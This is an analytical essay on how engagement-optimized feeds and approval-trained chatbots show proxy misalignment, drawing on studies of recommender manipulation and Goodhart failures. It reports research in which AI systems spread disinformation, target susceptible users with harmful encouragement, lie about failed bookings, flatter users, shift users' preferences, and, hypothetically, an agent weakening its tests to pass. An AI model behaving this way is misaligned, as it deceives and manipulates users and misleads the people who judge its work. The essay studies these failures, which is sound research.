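The 188.6% increase is the largest of the 20 changes in the main experiment. Across both models and both training methods, the average change in disinformation on social media was +71.1%, but this average is high because Qwen started from a very low rate. The average rate rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, or about 11%. For sales and elections, the paper's abstract also pairs a gain from one training run with a harm from another. For example, it lists Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes alongside Qwen's increase in disinformation.

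The result also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, disinformation then rose by 9.2% on social media and did not change in campaign statements. Populist rhetoric and misrepresented products increased with both audiences, so the evidence for those is stronger than the evidence for fabricated news.

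The simulated readers also had to choose one of two posts, whereas a platform's users can ignore both, look up a false claim or read a correction in the replies. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might penalize fabrications, and that a simulated audience might prefer its own style of writing. They tested real people only on sales, where participants chose the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This supports using simulated readers to predict which product description people will prefer, but it provides little evidence about how people react to a false death toll.

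The measure of disinformation is uncertain too, because people checked only 20 of the labels on social media posts and disagreed with two. Training a model on randomly chosen versions would be a useful control, since further training alone might make a small model less accurate. A stronger test would be to show real users posts by the trained and untrained models, then record the users' reactions and the accuracy of the posts they preferred.

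### Singling out easily influenced users

A chatbot can also learn to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence, and some approved of answers that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

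Invented approval rates show why this can happen:

| Answer | The susceptible 2% | The other 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 30% approve | 70% approve |
| Encouragement | 90% approve | 10% approve |

Giving everyone sound advice gets 69.2% approval overall, giving everyone encouragement gets 11.6%, and encouraging only the susceptible users gets 70.4%. Training will favour the third policy if the conversations contain clues to who is susceptible, but a company that tracked only average approval would see it rise by just 1.2 points compared with sound advice for everyone. Personalized feeds and advertising can produce a similar pattern. For example, Meta's system showed more scam advertisements to people who had clicked on one.

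Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and they showed no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In a travel-booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

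The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the study can't show how many real people would do the same. It does show that a small group of such users can be enough to train a model to give harmful answers.

### Chatbots tuned to bring users back

More recent work suggests that a chatbot can be tuned for retention without these effects if the reward includes other signals. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) studies Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. The reward is a weighted sum of predicted user behaviours, like X's scoring formula. The main version uses 26 signals, including whether the user gains an insight, agrees, complains or comes back.

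Zhu and colleagues first used different sets of weights to choose among candidate replies in simulated conversations. Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the full formula's gain in predicted retention, but users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. The researchers interpret the drop in distress as a sign that users disclosed less, not that they felt better. Rewarding long messages from users elicited rumination and distress. Rewarding predicted return alone produced about half the full formula's gain.

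Training the chatbot on the full formula with reinforcement learning, instead of using the formula to choose replies, created new problems. The chatbot's replies grew from 116 words to 253 without adding much, and simulated users disengaged more often. The formula was therefore safer for choosing replies than for training, so one that works acceptably in a feed may not be a safe reward for a chatbot.

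The company released a version it had trained more cautiously, on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, this version raised the share who returned after seven days by 2.60 percentage points over the existing chatbot. Users also expressed more positive feelings and more insights. Most of the authors work for Slingshot. They did not measure symptoms of depression, and they tested only the formula that looked best in simulation because they considered the single-signal versions too risky for vulnerable users.

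Two other studies suggest what a cruder measure of engagement might reward. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) finds that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of companion chatbots to lower well-being later. Neither study varied the chatbots' training, and lonely or infatuated people may simply talk to chatbots more.

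None of these studies covers a feed in which a model writes new posts for each viewer. A company that built such a feed could use its existing predictions of likes, replies and viewing time directly as the model's reward.

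## What can be inferred about more capable AI systems

Researchers have long used feeds as a warning about more capable AI. Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), in *Unknowable Manipulators*, argued that a sufficiently sophisticated feed algorithm could learn to manipulate its users, because it has huge amounts of data about them and constant feedback on what works. The wider argument from feeds to advanced AI needs at least five premises:

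1. Feeds maximize a proxy that leaves out things people value, such as accuracy.
2. Maximizing the proxy has made some of those things worse.
3. The harm came from the gap between the proxy and the target, so a better-intentioned company or different users would not have prevented it.
4. More capable AI systems will also maximize incomplete proxies, and will do it more effectively.
5. People will not correct the proxies before serious harm occurs.

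The claim that feeds leave out accuracy is the safest of these, since X's published formula has no term for whether a post is true. Whether maximizing engagement made things worse depends on the outcome. There is good evidence that it did for hostility, which was more common in the ranked feeds of both Twitter and Facebook than in chronological ones. For false content, there is evidence against particular parts of Facebook's formula, such as the downstream term, but Facebook's ranked feed as a whole showed people less from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did. The evidence therefore doesn't support an argument that starts from the claim that ranking filled feeds with lies. An argument can start from hostility or from specific terms in the formula, but it still has to establish what caused the harm.

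### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its link with a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from random error. If a measure equals the goal plus noise, the posts with the highest scores tend to be good but also lucky. For example, a video may score well because some viewers fell asleep while it played. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, a post that scores 4 points above average can be expected to be only 2 points better than average, and one that scores 6 points above, only 3 points better. This explains why top-ranked posts disappoint, but not why they would do harm, because posts with higher scores are still better on average.

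The result changes if the errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring items. Facebook's scores may have had such errors, since a few posts scored millions of times the average, and it is hard to believe that any post was that much more valuable. Nobody has published data on whether those posts were worse than others.

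Extremal failure occurs when optimization moves a system outside the range in which people observed the link between the measure and the goal. A post with 20 comments may have started a good conversation, while the BuzzFeed post with 16,000 comments started a fight about race. It is uncertain whether this is an example of extremal failure, because Facebook has not published users' satisfaction at each number of comments, and fights may have been just as common among posts with 20. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on theoretical problems in AI safety, considers extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour can change sharply as a system is scaled up. If so, years of acceptable results from a weak optimizer are only limited evidence that a stronger one will also produce acceptable results.

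Causal failure occurs when someone raises a measure without affecting the goal it used to accompany. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' marks by altering them, but the pupils learn nothing more. Facebook's 2018 change to its feed ranking may be another example. Contact with friends was correlated with well-being, so the company promoted posts that drew comments, and many users then said their feeds had got worse. But the comments may also have changed as publishers adapted, which would make this partly a case of adversarial failure.

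Adversarial failure involves other people pursuing their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category the "cobra effect", named after a story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Publishers who wrote angrier posts after Facebook began to reward comments fit this category well. The networks that used false identities to spread political posts are a slightly different case, since some had political aims before any ranking rewarded them.

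In both cases, the people gaming the measure were outside the ranking system. Feeds offer no clear example of an AI system that itself works to deceive the people who score it, so they provide almost no evidence for or against this danger. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture such deception either, because their models were too weak. They warned that their formulas might stop holding once models become capable of it.

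### When an incomplete objective must do harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective necessarily makes things worse. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. Because resources are limited, the attributes cannot all increase forever. A person gives an AI system a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the system raises the proxy as far as it can.

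Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. This table follows one possible path, with invented starting values and the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
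|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the neglected attributes, revenue and engagement quality, take few resources to improve. It peaks when all four attributes are equal, then falls below its starting value while the proxy keeps rising.

In this example the loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility eventually drops below any level one cares to name if three conditions hold:

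- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of possible states with U ≥ u is closed and bounded for every u.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can become bad enough.
- The proxy never changes, and the system pushes it to its maximum.

Diminishing returns help satisfy the first condition. The more of an attribute people already have, the less they gain from another unit relative to the resources it uses up.

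Feeds meet these conditions only in part. Attention is limited, and engagement formulas leave out attributes that people value. But Facebook's ranking had not reached the point where any gain in accuracy must reduce engagement, as its cut to the angry reaction's weight showed. Some losses are also limited, because users in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues stop visiting once a feed leaves them worse off. People harmed by what others read cannot limit their losses this way.

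The worst match is the fixed proxy. X and Facebook have changed their formulas many times, so the theorem does not imply that feeds must get worse without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such updates can help. If a person keeps choosing a proxy made of the attributes that matter most at the time, small gains in the proxy also raise utility. This holds only close to the current state of the world, so the person has to revise the proxy before the system has moved too far:

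speed of change × time between revisions ≤ safe distance

A system that changes the world 100 times as fast would need its objective revised 100 times as often to keep the same guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the system wastes no resources and leaves people free to change its objective. If the system can do unlimited damage for a tiny gain in the proxy, only switching it off immediately rules out a loss.

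Another solution is to stop the system from affecting anything its proxy leaves out. Gains in the proxy are then real gains, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. Both solutions require whoever controls the objective to care about the same things as the people the system affects.

### The company, the users and the proxy

One objection to the argument from feeds is that the ranker did what its owner wanted, so the conflict was between the company and the public, and the lesson is about regulating companies. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes a related distinction between delegating a task to a person and delegating it to an AI system. A person's interests may conflict with those of whoever delegated the task. An AI system has no interests of its own, so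 the conflict arises because nobody can specify its objective completely.

Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms support the objection, since Meta earned money from them, but other episodes do not. YouTube kept more of its viewers in the long run after it stopped ranking videos by clicks, and watch time eventually rose after it demoted tabloid-style videos. Facebook gained no activity from giving weight to angry reactions. In these cases the proxy failed by the company's own standard, and this kind of failure could recur in an AI system whose developer has good intentions.

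False content is a harder case because people who believe it have little reason to leave the platform. When false posts spread for this reason, their spread is evidence about companies' incentives as much as about proxies.

Another objection is that people seek out much of what they see. Most of the untrustworthy content that Americans saw on Facebook in 2020 came from sources they had chosen to follow, and heavy viewers of far-right YouTube videos chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have given them. This weakens the case that ranking was the main cause of the exposure, but it does not show that people approved of what they saw. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, users preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those in the engagement-ranked feed. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions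 on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views in general over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

To the extent that what users want explains what they see, feeds support a different warning about AI. A system that gives users exactly what they want can still leave the public misinformed, and measuring users' wishes more accurately would not fix that.

### The claim that recommenders change people

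The demand objection assumes that people's tastes exist before the feed responds to them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that recommenders change those tastes. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that made the claim well known. Russell writes that an algorithm that maximizes clicks can get more of them by changing people than by just showing them what they like. It can make people more predictable, for instance by making their politics more extreme, and then show them posts they are likely to click on.

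According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a recommender has an incentive to control users' opinions only if its choices affect those opinions and the changed opinions affect its objective. A formula like X's, which adds up predicted reactions to one post, doesn't reward making the user easier to please next month, but training a system by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over many visits does.

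Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a user called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each one after that, because Bob now likes them. The total becomes positive at the third step, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead converts Bob, while one that plans only one step ahead does not.

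Short horizons do not remove every such incentive. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. A company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore give the system a reason to change its users. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) adds that systems designed for long-term value still mostly measure it by whether people keep coming back, and successful manipulation would also bring them back.

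Simulations confirm that the incentive can work. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one trained to maximize engagement over a longer period. The simulated users' tastes could change, and some tastes made their choices easier to predict. The table shows the engagement each recommender achieved and how much the chosen items would have been worth by users' original tastes. The last row is for a recommender that was penalized for moving users away from their original tastes or from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

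| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by shifting users toward a taste that was easy to serve. What they ended up with had slightly negative value by their original standards. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30%.

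*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) reports a similar result with political content. The algorithm consistently learned to polarize simulated users with its early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably. In both studies, the researchers decided how the users would respond. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

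In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Russell said that algorithms had learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", but that the companies held the data needed to check this.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Real feeds have lasting effects on people. In one experiment, X users who moved to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. But the experiment did not test whether those users became easier to predict, or whether X's system selected posts because of their effect on later behaviour, since a recommender can change people without selecting posts for that effect.

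*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok users, provides some evidence against Russell's claim. Users' interests kept changing, and the researchers' software was only 70% accurate at predicting whether someone would watch more than a tenth of a video. But TikTok's own predictions may be better, and the accuracy figure does not show whether the same people were even harder to predict when they joined.

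*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment whose results one could easily mistake for a change in users' tastes. Between 1 and 5 a.m., a large short-video platform tried to get randomly chosen users to go to bed by showing them more videos of celebrities telling them to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and total use by 2.18%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

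Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked, so it had little data on how they would react to more. The campaign supplied that data, and the system went on recommending related videos afterwards. If this is right, the system picked up on a taste these users already had, and their preferences need not have changed. The episode also shows how a correction can fail, because the recommender responded to people's reactions to the sleep videos by giving them more to watch.

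A platform's audience can also change without anyone changing their mind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of an outlet that publishes inflammatory material, which attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. Its audience is then more extreme on average, and a recommender's performance may appear to improve.

A platform could separate these explanations by randomly assigning new users to a short-horizon or long-horizon recommender for a year. It could then show everyone, including users who had left, the same random selection of posts and measure how accurately a model predicts their reactions. If Russell is right, the long-horizon group should have become more predictable. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that researchers would still have to make a value judgment about whether the change was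 harmful, since education changes people's tastes too.

For now, the theory supports a conditional warning: if a system has a long horizon and can influence the people who score it, it has an incentive to change them. The published evidence does not show that feeds have done this deliberately or on a large scale, and it does not support Russell's stronger suggestion that feed algorithms contributed to a resurgence of fascism.

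### Writing content and modelling the target

Feeds may be a weak guide to advanced AI because rankers only select from posts that people have already written. A ranker can't show a lie more persuasive than those already posted. Publishers loosen this limit by adapting to the ranking, but adapting takes weeks or months, and some refuse to do it. Models that write their own text don't have this limit, and the trained models in *Moloch's Bargain* produced false claims despite instructions to be truthful.

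The division between ranking content and writing it is also disappearing. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) describes work on language models that write headlines for personalized recommendation. Some of the resulting problems would be hard to predict from older feeds. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) warns that a well-meant instruction such as "use a positive tone" can lead a model to sanitize content, which makes safety software less likely to flag it.

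Greater capability could also reduce the problem. A system that understands people well might model the intended goal directly instead of counting clicks. Language models can already recognize hostility in posts, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models allow more optimization before true performance declines. In some tasks, the measure also nearly matches the goal, as when a computer checks a mathematical proof. The premise that capable systems will pursue bad proxies is therefore much stronger for advice, persuasion and companionship than for mathematics.

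A model's understanding of the intended goal is not enough if training rewards something else. A chatbot may be able to identify flattery in a text and still flatter its users because they click thumbs-up when it does, as happened with GPT-4o. The developer would have to make the model's understanding part of the training objective, and optimization would then favor outputs that score well because of any mistakes in that understanding.

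A further difficulty is that a person's wishes change, and the system can affect how. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. They compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's wishes should count, including these four:

| Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Judge each moment by what the person wants then | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
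| Judge everything by what the person wanted at the start | Can prevent people from legitimately changing their minds |
| Judge everything by what the person wants at the end | Ignores any objection the person had before the change |
| Accept only plans that every possible version of the person prefers to doing nothing | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

All eight rules either encouraged unwanted influence or were too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues do not conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

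Russell proposes building systems that are uncertain about what people want, which gives the systems a reason to ask before acting and to accept being switched off. He told the World Economic Forum that "there isn't a good answer" for people whose preferences are changing. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that designers need to learn what people want their own preferences to be. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, but notes that a platform loses money if the answer is "less".

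### Feeds, chatbots and autonomous agents

An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing software, testing it and putting it online. Agents differ from feeds in most of the ways that affect how a bad proxy does harm:

| Property | Feed | Chatbot trained on approval | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of optimization | Selects from perhaps 1,500 candidate posts | Training changes the model until its answers score well | Training changes the model, which can also try many approaches during a task |
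| Ability to create content | None, unless the platform adds a generative model | Writes every answer | Writes text and code, and acts on other systems |
| Planning | Usually scores one post at a time | Usually one answer, sometimes a whole conversation | Many steps towards a goal |
| Speed of correction | New weights take effect quickly, but publishers' habits and users' follows last | The company can restore an earlier model in about a day | People can stop the agent but can't undo everything it has done |
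| Who sets the objective | The platform | The developer, using ratings from users or paid workers | The developer sets the training objective and the user sets the task |

Optimization exploits whatever a measure leaves out, to an extent that depends on how strong the optimization is. This applies to more capable AI systems as well as to feeds. For instance, an agent rewarded when its software passes a set of tests could gain by weakening the tests. Feeds show that omissions can cause trouble even when the optimizer is fairly weak. They can't show how fast the trouble grows with capability, because no one has measured the same harm while varying only the strength of a feed's optimization.

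The evidence about publishers comes from systems that rank posts but cannot write them, so a bad objective changes what is written only when publishers adapt to it. A chatbot or an agent produces its own output, so a bad objective can affect that output as soon as training ends. The fault is also easier to find, because a developer can test a model's answers before release, whereas Facebook could not have tested in advance how Polish political parties would react to its new formula.

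The concern that an AI system will change people's preferences depends on the system planning ahead and having repeated contact with them. It applies most directly to a chatbot or agent that remembers a user for months and is rewarded according to that user's later behaviour. An agent that repairs software may plan just as far ahead but has less opportunity to influence the person who judges its work. A developer can weaken the incentive to change users' preferences by not rewarding return visits, though training on users' ratings of single answers can still encourage flattery.

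Whether people will correct a bad proxy in time depends on how quickly they respond and how quickly it does harm. Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions, and its feed remained usable throughout. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users noticed the flattery quickly. A response as slow as Facebook's would be much more dangerous with an agent that can delete records or move money. But an agent's mistakes may be easier to notice, since a customer whose software stops working will complain sooner than a reader who has come to believe something false.

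A company may leave a known fault in place when the proxy makes it money, even if its engineers understand the fault and have a working fix. Facebook, for example, hesitated to remove the downstream term from all posts. The same could happen at an AI company whose income depends on how often people use its chatbot, with today's models or with much more capable ones.

This weakens the hope that better understanding of AI systems will be enough to make them safe. It applies less to faults that paying customers notice and dislike, because fixing those is good for business. The faults most likely to last are those that harm people other than those customers, or that cause harm long after the company has earned the revenue.
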